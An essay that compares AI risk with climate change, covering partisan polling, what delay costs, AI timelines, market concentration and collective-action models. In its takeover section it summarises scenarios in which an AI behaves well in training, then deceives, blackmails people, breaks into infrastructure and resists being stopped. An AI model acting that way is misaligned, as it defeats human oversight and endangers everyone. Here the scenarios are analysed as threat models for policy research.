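The same person might worry about both AI and climate change for at least two reasons. Some people may worry more than others about everything. Or both worries may be part of a political outlook that includes, for example, distrust of big companies and support for regulation.

These explanations make different predictions. If general worry explains the link between AI and climate worry, people who fear AI should also be more afraid of terrorism, crime and pandemics, and the link should appear among both Republicans and Democrats. If ideology explains it, AI worry should go together with other worries common on the left, but not with worry about illegal immigration, and the link should shrink a lot when researchers compare people with the same politics.

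The best evidence on this compares people's different worries about AI. Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes a study by Clearer Thinking, which makes psychology tools and runs surveys. In October 2025, it asked 403 Americans, recruited online, how concerned they were about 16 possible harms from AI, including job losses, deepfakes, weaponized drones and superintelligence. People who worried about one harm tended to worry about the rest. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half the variation in answers.

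Political outlook did not predict overall concern. More conservative participants were slightly less worried about AI increasing inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and discriminating between groups (−0.16), but politics had no notable relationship with the other 14 concerns. Inequality and discrimination were partisan subjects long before anyone connected them with AI, so participants seem to be applying their existing ideology to particular AI issues, on top of a general tendency to worry.

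I put only moderate weight on the study. Participants answered 16 similar questions in a row on the same scale, and some people habitually pick high numbers, which would produce correlations without any shared worry. The regression also included three overlapping measures of political outlook (general, fiscal and social), which can make each look unimportant. The simple correlations don't have that problem, but with 403 people each has a margin of error of about 0.1, so a weak political link could still exist. The study also left out AI's environmental effects, where Annenberg found one of the widest party gaps.

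The history of the party gap is better evidence against a strong ideological link. Democrats have been much more worried than Republicans about climate change for two decades. If the same outlook reliably produced worry about AI, they would have been more worried about AI all along too. But in the GovAI survey, Democrats supported developing AI more than otherwise similar Republicans did, by 0.2 standard deviations, and in Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys they were less concerned about it. An ideological link may be forming now, but it can't have existed for long.

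I would guess that a survey of Americans would find a modest positive correlation between concern about AI risk and concern about climate change. Most of it would probably come from a general tendency to worry, with a smaller but growing contribution from party. I'd expect party's contribution to be even smaller in countries where climate change divides the parties less.

### What a single survey can't show

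Even a strong correlation between worry about AI and worry about climate change wouldn't show that one causes the other. Concern about climate change might make people receptive to warnings about AI. People who already dislike AI might worry more about emissions when they see news about data centers. Or people who distrust large companies might blame them for both problems. A single survey would give much the same results in all three cases.

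Surveying the same people more than once gives slightly better evidence about cause. Annenberg surveyed 1,241 adults in the spring of 2026 and again that summer. If the surveys had included a climate question, researchers could have checked whether people who were worried about climate in the spring became more worried about AI by the summer. That wouldn't have proved that one worry caused the other, but it would have shown which came first.

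The repeat interviews also show that views of AI aren't very settled. People's answers about AI's overall effect on the country correlated at 0.64 between the two surveys, and their answers about local data centers correlated at 0.55. Republican opposition to data centers rose from 39% to 54% in those four months, nearly to where Democrats had been in the spring.

Unsettled answers make links between attitudes look weaker than they are. If the correlation of 0.64 falls short of 1 only because of random error in how people answer, a true correlation of 0.5 between AI worry and climate worry would appear in a survey as about 0.5 × √0.64 = 0.4, even if the climate question were perfectly accurate. Some of the change between surveys was surely real, so the distortion is probably smaller, but a weak correlation in a survey could still understate the true one.

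### Is extinction risk different?

Most of these polls ask about "AI", which respondents could take to mean chatbots, job losses or data centers. Attitudes to the risk of an AI catastrophe might follow party either more or less closely than the answers to these polls do.

Some evidence suggests that attitudes to advanced AI divide less along political lines than attitudes to AI in general. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to the AP-NORC question about keeping AI under human control, the one closest to loss of control, even though they differed by 22 points on whether AI was moving too fast. In the Clearer Thinking study, worry about superintelligence had no notable relationship with conservatism. GovAI asked separately about support for AI and for high-level machine intelligence. The partisan difference was 0.20 standard deviations for AI but 0.11 for high-level machine intelligence,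 where it was no longer statistically significant. The correlation between support for the two was 0.61, so people's views of AI in general were a decent but incomplete guide to their views of much more capable systems.

None of these questions refers to extinction, though, and it's easy to agree that humans should stay in control when you aren't told what you might have to give up. People may also have different risks in mind. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots turn on humanity, but his main concern about AI was that self-driving trucks would take his job. To find out whether views on extinction risk are partisan, a pollster would have to ask about it directly, and then ask whether people would accept slower progress, or a rule they disliked, to reduce it.

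## Does the comparison make AI harm sound slow?

How soon people expect harm from AI probably affects whether they would accept slower progress, and the climate comparison may suggest that the harm is decades away. That is roughly right for some accounts of AI catastrophe and badly wrong for others. Forecasters also disagree about whether the most powerful systems are one year away or more than a decade away.

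### What a year's delay costs

Warming is a *stock problem*, meaning that the harm grows with an accumulated total. Carbon dioxide affects the climate for so long that the temperature depends mainly on how much people have ever emitted and hardly at all on when they emitted it. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gives a best estimate of 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. The world emits about 42 billion tonnes a year, including emissions from deforestation and other land use. If governments start cutting emissions a year later than planned and then follow the same path, the extra warming is about

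0.45 × 42 / 1,000 ≈ 0.02°C.

When a country delays cutting emissions by a year, the harm is small and about the same whichever year it is. Ten years of delay at current emissions do ten times as much harm as one. A country that starts late can also make up some of the loss by cutting faster or, at great expense, by removing carbon dioxide from the air.

Delay has a different effect when there is an unknown threshold at which AI could escape human control, which Newman set aside. Waiting a year to impose limits does no harm if capability stays below the threshold that year, but could be catastrophic if capability crosses it.

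For example, suppose that without limits, the chance of catastrophe is 1% in the first year and doubles every year after that. Suppose also that limits remove all the remaining risk once they start. These numbers are invented. The chance of a catastrophe by the end of year *n* is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where p₁ is the first year's risk, p₂ the second's and so on.

| Years of delay | Risk in the latest year | Total risk so far | Added by the latest year (points) | Extra warming from the same delay |
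|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0 | 0.02°C |
| 2 | 2% | 3.0% | 2.0 | 0.04°C |
| 3 | 4% | 6.9% | 3.9 | 0.06°C |
| 4 | 8% | 14.3% | 7.5 | 0.08°C |
| 5 | 16% | 28.0% | 13.7 | 0.09°C |
| 6 | 32% | 51.1% | 23.0 | 0.11°C |

The sixth year of delay adds 23 times as much expected harm as the first. There is a 72% chance that the first five years pass without a catastrophe. Skeptics could then cite five years of false alarms just before the most dangerous year so far. With warming, by contrast, thermometers would show the damage building up.

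The actual yearly risk might not double, and it could even fall if safety research gets ahead of capability. In that case, each further year of delay would do less harm than the last. But someone who uses climate change to estimate the harm from delay will assume that it stays small and steady, which nobody has shown for AI.

### Why there may be no second attempt

The best-known account of a sudden takeover comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out their book's argument. Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, but nobody directly chooses the model's goals. The model may therefore behave well in training and pursue other goals once it has more power. Similarly, evolution gave humans a taste for sugar, which is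 rich in energy, and humans later invented sucralose, which provides none.

Such a system wouldn't need to hate people to harm them. People destroy orangutans' habitat because they want the land, and most of them wish orangutans no harm. The AI could start by getting money and persuading or blackmailing people into acting for it. It could then break into the systems that run infrastructure, and eventually control machinery and robots of its own. It could copy itself almost instantly, whereas raising a child to adulthood takes about 20 years.

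Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". *Irretrievability* (Yudkowsky, 2026) illustrates this with NASA's Viking 1 Mars lander. In November 1982, engineers sent it a software update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so they could never send another one. An AI that had overpowered people would likewise have removed their means of correcting it. Tests on weaker systems help, but a system that reasons well has reason to behave well while it is too weak to win, so its good behavior is little evidence of what a stronger one would do.

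This argument applies even if the takeover takes time. Germany's invasion of France in 1940 was continuous, with one battalion crossing the border after another, but France had no time between battalions to rebuild its fortifications. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay put this in terms of control theory, where a system is lost when it drifts off course faster than its controller can correct it. By that standard, a danger that develops over five years is too fast for diplomacy that takes 27 years.

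Critics think people will get more useful practice than this suggests. Comments on the essay quote the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects people to learn a lot about alignment through experiments and by trial and error, and Sam Marks, who argues that AI systems may try to deceive people before they're good at it. Joe Carlsmith, in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, ties the idea of a first critical try to the first point at which AIs could disempower everyone if they tried, and adds "if there is one". Lawfare considers the book's thesis unproven because nobody has settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

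Yudkowsky agrees that people can learn from weaker systems, so the dispute is about whether they can learn enough. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports the critics, because people discovered it and the UN AI panel quickly published the lessons. But a warning helps only if developers act on it before the next system is strong enough to make the same failure permanent.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

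Other researchers think AI could cause an existential catastrophe without a sudden takeover. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes *decisive* risk, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover causes the catastrophe, from *accumulative* risk, in which smaller harms usually classed as ethical or social problems build up until they pass a critical threshold.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) summarizes Kasirzadeh's main scenario, in which AI assistants manipulate people, cyberattacks and biological threats multiply, surveillance spreads, trust declines, economies become unstable and governments infringe rights. These problems slowly converge and weaken society's ability to cope, until a chain of events leads to irreversible collapse. The collapse may therefore be abrupt, even though its causes accumulate gradually.

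*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that needs neither a final shock nor an AI that seeks power. It starts from the observation that economies and governments now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems can't function without people. Labor has received around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies need workers, workers spend their wages, and so companies make what workers want.

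If AI can do nearly all cognitive work better and more cheaply, this arrangement breaks down. Companies that keep humans in charge lose to companies that don't, and wages stop being people's main source of income. Governments can raise taxes from AI profits, so they have less reason to keep citizens productive or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue. Human soldiers and police can refuse orders, which has always limited what rulers can do, but automated forces might not refuse. Culture could also drift away from human interests as machines produce more of it.

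People would presumably notice and try to stop this, but fixing one part may weaken another. Suppose the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Citizens then depend on a state that no longer needs them. The companies can also use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. At first people might be richer than ever while losing their say over the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worst case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can't meet their basic needs. The paper says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough.

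Jedlička objects that both accounts show society sliding toward catastrophe without serious opposition. The feedback loops in these accounts only make things worse, but historically people have often organized against technologies or changed how they used them. Jedlička also argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause sudden social upheaval before any such system arrives.

The objection is stronger against the claim that disempowerment is likely than against the claim that it's possible. Most Americans in both parties already want more regulation of AI, which is some evidence that people would resist. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance becomes harder as people lose economic and political leverage. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, when the harm is least visible.

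### Which account does climate change resemble?

Climate change is much more like gradual disempowerment than like a takeover. In both climate change and gradual disempowerment, many companies and governments take steps that make sense for each of them, those that hold back lose ground to competitors, and no single year is decisive. Someone who hears "AI risk is like climate change" and imagines a slow decline has understood the comparison reasonably well, but the speaker often means a takeover.

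Even AI harm that accumulates gradually differs from warming in ways that affect how long people can safely wait. Gradual disempowerment directly takes away citizens' votes and workers' bargaining power, which warming doesn't, so people become less able to act the longer they wait. It's also harder to track than warming, because measures of human influence have only been proposed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make.

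Gradual harm can also happen fast. Gradual disempowerment requires AI to replace people step by step, and those steps could come quickly if AI capabilities grow as fast as some forecasters expect.

### Do tipping points rescue the comparison?

Defenders of the comparison can reply that the climate has abrupt parts too. A *tipping point* is a level of warming beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself, even if the temperature stops rising. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Science* in 2022. These are four of their estimates:

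| Part of the climate system | Warming that would tip it: best estimate (range) | Time for the change to play out |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical coral reefs | 1.5°C (1.0–2.0) | About 10 years |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0°C (1.4–8.0) | About 50 years |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C (2.0–6.0) | About 100 years |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3.0) | About 10,000 years |

The ranges are wide, so scientists can't say which 0.02°C would cross a threshold. These hidden thresholds make warming less like a pure stock problem than the calculation above suggests. Newman concedes in a footnote to Second Thoughts that tipping points are an exception to the smooth picture of warming, but adds that their significance is debated and that nobody knows precisely where they lie.

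Uncertainty about where a tipping point lies can also make cooperation harder. In 2012, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published an experiment in which groups of players could pay to avoid a shared catastrophe. Most groups avoided it when they knew how much they had to contribute, but groups almost always failed when they knew only that the required amount lay somewhere in a wide range, because each player was tempted to gamble that a bit less would be enough. Uncertainty about the catastrophe's severity mattered much less. If this carries over to AI, the fact that nobody knows where the dangerous level is may matter more for an agreement than arguments about how severe the danger is.

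Tipping points give climate change two features of an AI takeover, a hidden threshold and the difficulty of going back, but not the same speed. Even the Atlantic circulation would take decades to shut down, which leaves time to move crops and people. Unlike a melting ice sheet, an AI system might also conceal what it was doing and resist attempts to stop it. Tipping points help the comparison only if listeners think of them when they hear "climate change". An advocate who means tipping points would do better to name them and say that an AI takeover could be much faster.

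### How much time is there?

The strongest reason to worry that the comparison makes AI harm sound slow is that some AI timelines have become very short. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the November 2026 forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. All the forecasters now think that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

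Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because AI is doing part of the research. They calculate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, they had estimated a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with their most aggressive model. They published quickly and acknowledge that the modeling may contain errors.

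Others have also shortened their forecasts. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow, and the risk of an AI takeover in that time at closer to 10% than 1%. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Patel now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

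Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026). The main disagreement is about whether AI systems could keep improving AI research without much more computing power or data, making something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil puts the chance of this within three years at 10–20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. They agree that either probability is high enough to require a serious plan.

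Climate diplomacy took 27 years to get from the founding of the IPCC in 1988 to the Paris Agreement in 2015. The UN AI panel began work in 2026, so at the same pace, an AI equivalent of the Paris Agreement would come in 2053. The table shows how far climate diplomacy had got in the time each forecast allows.

| Forecast | Date | Years after 2026 | Climate diplomacy at the same stage |
|---|---|---|---|
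| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | 2027 | 1 | 1989: the IPCC had not yet published a report |
| AI as good as top experts in every field (Patel) | 2030 | 4 | 1992: a framework treaty without binding cuts |
| Full automation (Erdil) | 2040 | 14 | 2002: the Kyoto Protocol was signed but not yet in force |

The forecasts use different milestones, and none is itself a catastrophe. The forecast dates also change a lot. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, a change made over about three months. But even Erdil's date would give AI diplomacy only about half the time that climate diplomacy took.

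### Does a distant danger weaken support for action?

Making AI harm sound slow would do the most damage if people supported less action against dangers that seem far off. Psychologists use the term *psychological distance* for how remote something feels, whether in time, place or likelihood, or because it happens to other people. In 2012, Alexa Spence and colleagues reported a survey of about 1,800 people in Britain. Those who saw climate change as closer tended to be more concerned about it. But people who expected it to hit developing countries hardest were more willing to act, so distance didn't always reduce motivation.

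Experiments find small effects. In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a test of 11 climate messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer strengthened belief in it the most, but only by 2.3 percentage points. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation, which drew attention to the distant future, raised support for climate policies the most, by 2.6 points.

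Climate change may not seem distant to most people now. Anne van Valkengoed and colleagues argued in 2023 that researchers overestimate how remote people find it, and that making it feel closer doesn't reliably increase action. But American Democrats and Republicans disagree sharply about whether the effects of warming have begun, so the comparison could suggest a present danger to many Democrats and a remote or doubtful one to many Republicans.

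Gradualness may be a bigger problem than distance. In a 2019 study of Twitter posts, Frances Moore and colleagues found that people commented less on unusual temperatures as they recurred, and seemed to base their sense of normal weather on conditions from roughly two to eight years earlier. If people get used to AI systems in the same way, each new ability or incident may seem unremarkable soon after it appears. That would make gradual disempowerment easier to miss, whether or not anyone compared AI risk to climate change.

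These studies suggest that making AI harm sound slow would reduce support for action only a little. The comparison probably does more harm to planning, because people who already want to act may choose measures that take decades. The experiment proposed earlier, on party and the climate comparison, could check both effects with two extra questions, asking participants when they expect serious harm from AI and how soon governments need to act.

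### Newman's long game, three years later

Newman's 2023 advice to "play a long game" is an example of such a plan. Newman assumed that society already knew roughly how to handle the disruptions of the next few years.

That premise now seems to have been stated too confidently. Little more than three years later, the Hugging Face break-in had happened and Christiano put the risk of a takeover within a year at around 10%. The premise could still be right, since no AI catastrophe has happened and Erdil's forecast would leave time for much of what Newman recommends.

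Much of Newman's advice has held up better than its premise. He wanted advocates to build capable organizations before they knew exactly which policies they would need. METR estimated Anthropic's progress after spending three months embedded in the company, and a group that had started from nothing in 2026 would have struggled to get that access or use it well. Building expertise and relationships early is useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2040.

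The advice to shift public opinion patiently and let small victories build momentum depends much more on the date. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. Christiano wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Erdil thinks it's too early to pause.

Newman allowed for this disagreement, writing that if AI moves much faster than climate change, either safety work must speed up too or regulation must slow AI down. A pause could provide the years that a long-term strategy needs, but advocates would have to win that pause with the organizations and public support they have now.

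## Is AI risk caused by a few developers or by everyone?

Pausing frontier AI would require far fewer people to agree than making deep cuts in emissions would. Billions of people burn fuel or buy things made with it, while a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most capable AI models. These companies are called *frontier developers*. Critics of the climate comparison object that it hides this difference and makes the public seem jointly responsible for AI risk.

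The objection is right that a few developers build the best AI models today. But relatively few companies produce the world's fossil fuels too, and other people can soon download models nearly as good as the best ones.

### How concentrated is AI development?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. UN News and others add these to get the widely quoted 90% for the two countries. That figure is based on where the machines are located and leaves out small or secret clusters, so it isn't a share of all the world's AI computing power. The United States has a smaller lead in notable models. American institutions produced 59 in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies developed 91% of them.

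Even fewer companies dominate the supply of advanced chips. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, and NVIDIA in the United States designs most AI chips. Each reportedly has at least 80% of its market. Governments could therefore do a lot to limit frontier AI by controlling what these three companies sell.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The companies that own the chips aren't always the ones that train the models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers five frontier developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use. A regulator could therefore reach those two through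 the companies they rent from as well as directly.

### Few companies produce most fossil fuels

Climate change also seems to be caused by a small group if one counts emissions by producer instead of by consumer. InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* traces emissions to the companies that extracted the fuel or made the cement. In 2024, 32 companies accounted for over half of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement, down from 38 five years earlier.

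| | Fossil fuels and cement | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that account for half | 32, by emissions in 2024 | At most 4, by computing power owned in 2025 |
| Share of the five largest | 18% | 71% |
| Who owns the largest | Mostly governments | Mostly private investors |
| What customers do | Burn the fuel | Pay for the models, and sometimes misuse them |

(The "at most 4" follows from Epoch AI's estimate. If five companies own 71%, the largest four must own at least four-fifths of that, or 57%.)

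AI is clearly more concentrated, but "billions of emitters" describes only the people who burn fossil fuels, not the companies that sell them. Nearly 90% of the emissions that InfluenceMap tracks come from burning the products after their sale. When Saudi Aramco sells oil and a driver in Spain burns it, InfluenceMap attributes the carbon to Aramco, while Spain's national statistics attribute it to Spain. Both attributions are valid, since the emissions required both a seller and a buyer. Oil executives prefer to talk about the buyer. Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* quotes ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, describing oil as a product "in great demand".

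Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the UN AI panel, and their use attracts the investment that pays for the next model. Investors expect quick results, and governments want AI for economic growth and military strength. But a customer's contribution to the harm is harder to determine for AI than for climate. Leaving a car at home prevents a tiny but definite amount of warming, while nobody knows whether canceling a chatbot subscription lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe at all.

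Ownership may make AI easier to regulate than fossil fuels. The ten companies with the largest emissions in 2024 were all wholly or mostly state-owned, and Inside Climate News reports that governments which opposed a roadmap for phasing out fossil fuels controlled 17 of the top 20. Many governments would therefore have to shrink their own companies under a climate treaty. The US government doesn't own OpenAI or Google, so it would lose less revenue by restraining them, though it might think it was giving up a lead over China.

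### How long the leaders stay ahead

*Notes from the other existential risk* counted a handful of frontier labs "at least for now". That qualification matters because anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of open-weight models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched the best open-weight model's score on a set of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached those scores earlier with unreleased models, so closed models' real lead is probably somewhat longer.

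The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at 4–6 months when the test data are public but 8–10 months when they're private. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests may be the better guide. For cyberattacks, one of the more worrying abilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6–7 months in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, finds 4–7 months, compared with 6–10 months through most of 2025.

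These estimates are all under a year, so if a closed model gains a dangerous ability today, people will probably be able to download a model with a similar ability by this time next year.

Releasing a powerful model's weights quickly increases the number of people who can use it without its developer's permission, but that doesn't mean there will soon be hundreds of frontier developers. Training a model near the frontier still takes enormous computing power, and even running one can be difficult. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launching the earlier Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Releasing the weights let other organizations host and modify the model on their own machines.

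For misuse, that is the number to worry about. Once the weights are public, the developer can do almost nothing to stop malicious use, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't see what they're doing. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 each.

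If 100,000 people download a model and one in 10,000 people wants to do serious harm, the chance that none of the downloaders does is 0.9999^100,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Most malicious people lack the skill or materials to cause a catastrophe, even with a good model's help. But it isn't safe to rely on every downloader behaving well, so the last good opportunity for control is the developer's decision whether to publish the weights.

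If the danger of losing control comes from the most capable AI systems, then for now it starts with the few companies that train them. The "few developers" picture therefore describes a takeover by a frontier system much better than it describes a biological weapon built with a downloaded model.

### Why small groups find restraint easier

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups are better than large ones at providing things that benefit all their members, because each member of a small group gets a bigger share of the benefit.

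Suppose an actor loses 10 units by restraining itself and prevents 100 units of harm, which a group of *n* actors, itself included, would have shared equally. Its net gain from restraint is 100/*n* − 10, whatever the others do.

- One of five actors saves itself 20 by spending 10, so it restrains itself even if nobody else does.
- One of twenty saves itself 5 by spending 10, so it doesn't.

The break-even point is a group of ten. If everyone showed restraint, each actor would end up 90 better off in either group (5 × 20 − 10 in the small one, 20 × 5 − 10 in the large one). Members of the large group have just as much to gain from cooperation, but they are much less likely to cooperate without a treaty or a law.

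This is the best theoretical case for thinking AI risk is more tractable than climate change. But it assumes that the actors bear the harm themselves, and AI companies mostly wouldn't. If 90% of the harm fell on outsiders, the five actors would share only 10 of the 100. Each would have to spend 10 to save 2, so none would restrain itself. An executive who thinks AI could kill everyone has a personal reason to be careful, but a company would bear only a small part of the damage from, say, a cyberattack on hospitals. Governments are accountable for far more of the damage to their own populations, so the United States and China have better reasons for restraint than the companies based there.

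### When one failure is enough

In Olson's model, harm adds up, which fairly describes emissions. If fifty equal emitters promise cuts and each has a 90% chance of keeping its promise, the world can expect 45 of the fifty cuts, and so 90% of the benefit.

Some AI risks look more like a *weakest-link problem*, in which one party's failure is enough to cause the harm. A dike works this way, since water comes in wherever it is lowest. If any one developer could release a system that escapes human control, safety requires all of them to comply. If *n* developers each comply independently with probability *p*, the chance that they all comply is *pⁿ*.

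| Developers | All comply if each is 90% reliable | All comply if each is 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 98% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |

If each of five developers independently has a 90% chance of complying, there is a 41% chance that at least one won't, so having few actors helps much less here than in Olson's model. For a 90% chance that everyone complies, each developer would have to be 97.9% reliable if there were five of them, and 99.8% reliable if there were fifty.

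The 59% figure assumes that each developer complies or fails independently, which is a strong assumption. Developers under the same competent regulator might nearly all comply or nearly all fail together. If they always did the same thing, the chance that all five comply would be 90%. This is one argument for a common licensing system over five separate voluntary policies, though a single bad regulator could also let all five fail at once.

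It's also unclear how many AI risks are weakest-link problems. Gradual disempowerment builds up through many companies' decisions, so one careless company makes it only somewhat worse. And the first system to escape control might not win if defenders had better systems. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably disagree, because they don't expect the defenders' systems to be under control either.

### Why a race can defeat even five companies

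Olson's calculation leaves out what a company loses to competitors by holding back. Suppose a company that holds back alone loses another 15 in customers, staff and investment. One of five companies then gets 20 − 10 − 15 = −5 from acting alone, so it has no reason to do so, just as in the large group. If all five held back together, none would lose that 15 and each would still be 90 better off. Each company would therefore have good reason to sign an enforceable agreement, but not to hold back before the others do.

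*The AI Risk Spectrum* describes how one company could shorten its safety testing to release a model sooner, leading its rivals to do the same to keep up. They would all end up in roughly the same competitive positions as before, but with less testing than any of them wanted. The number of competitors hardly matters, since two are enough for this to happen.

Distrust can have the same effect even when companies aren't competing for customers. Suppose each of five companies would lose 20 units in a catastrophe and 10 by holding back, and all five must hold back to prevent the catastrophe. A company's restraint is then useful only if the other four hold back too.

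If a company thinks each of its four rivals is 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all four will is 0.9⁴, or 66%. Restraint is then worth 0.66 × 20 ≈ 13, which is more than the company loses by holding back. If it thinks each rival is 80% likely to hold back, the chance falls to 41% and restraint is worth only about 8, which is less than it loses. Restraint stops being worthwhile below about 84%. A company could thus go from careful to reckless because it had become slightly less confident in its rivals, who might then lose confidence in it. The common argument that "someone else will build it anyway" is a rough version of this calculation. It can be correct for each company even though all of them end in disaster if they act on it.

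This suggests that verification is very valuable. Letting each company see that the others are complying could raise everyone's confidence from 80% to 90%, even if companies still give up just as much by holding back.

Open-weight models make the race harder to stop. If the leading closed developers all paused tomorrow, the best open-weight model would catch up with their released models in about three months, assuming its developer could maintain its pace without leaders to learn from. An agreement to pause for longer than that would have to include Moonshot and other Chinese companies as well as American developers.

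### Personal footprints or named companies

Blaming everyone for AI risk implies that everyone should feel some guilt and change how they live, while blaming a few companies implies that governments should name those companies and regulate what they do.

Climate campaigners have used both messages, but oil companies have clearly favored the one that holds everyone responsible. The idea of a carbon footprint grew out of the "ecological footprint", which the researchers William Rees and Mathis Wackernagel developed in the 1990s. BP did a lot to popularize the carbon footprint. In the early 2000s it ran advertisements that asked people about theirs, and in 2004 it put a footprint calculator on its website. InfluenceMap links BP to 2.1% of all the carbon dioxide that fossil fuels and cement have ever produced.

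ExxonMobil did the same as BP. Supran and Oreskes analyzed the company's communications again in 2021 and found that its public statements made individuals seem responsible for warming by emphasizing consumers' demand for energy.

Personal footprints are real, and millions of people flying less would reduce emissions. But small personal steps may make bigger measures seem less necessary. In six experiments published in 2019, David Hagmann and colleagues found that people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a policy that enrolled households in green energy by default. The effect went away when the researchers explained how little the default would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. The experiments tested a mild government policy rather than a footprint calculator, so they are only indirect evidence that personal steps weaken support for bigger measures.

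The AI version of the footprint message would be advice to use chatbots sparingly and responsibly. That advice might be good for other reasons, but it would barely reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because users don't decide what a developer trains or when it releases a model. An AI company could use the message much as BP did, to shift responsibility onto its hundreds of millions of willing customers.

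A message about named companies leads more naturally to licensing. A developer would need a regulator's approval to train or release a model above some level of capability, and would have to provide evidence that the model was safe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites drug companies, which compete fiercely but rarely race to cut safety testing. They need approval before they can sell a drug, they face huge lawsuits if it hurts people, and doctors prefer medicines with a good record. But AI customers can't easily judge how safe a model is.

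Liability makes a company pay for harm to outsiders. In the earlier model, restraint cost the company 10 and saved it only 2. If courts could make it pay for another 10 units of the harm, restraint would save it 12, and it would choose restraint. Liability works only when the harm leaves a functioning court and a company rich enough to pay, so it can't deter companies from risking extinction.

Governments can act quickly against a single AI company. Rudaw reported that in June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to shut down its two most advanced models three days after their release. No government could stop a meaningful share of the world's emissions in that time. But a government could also abuse this power by shutting down a model to punish a company it disliked.

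The climate comparison can draw attention to companies' responsibility as well as to individuals' carbon footprints. New York has passed a law requiring fossil fuel companies to pay $75 billion for climate damage. In 2025 a German court dismissed a Peruvian farmer's lawsuit against the energy company RWE but accepted that companies could in principle be liable for such harm. Listeners who think of these cases will hear "AI is like climate change" as a call to hold companies responsible, but those who think of recycling and shorter showers won't. Advocates can't choose between these interpretations unless they name the companies.

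### The Montreal Protocol

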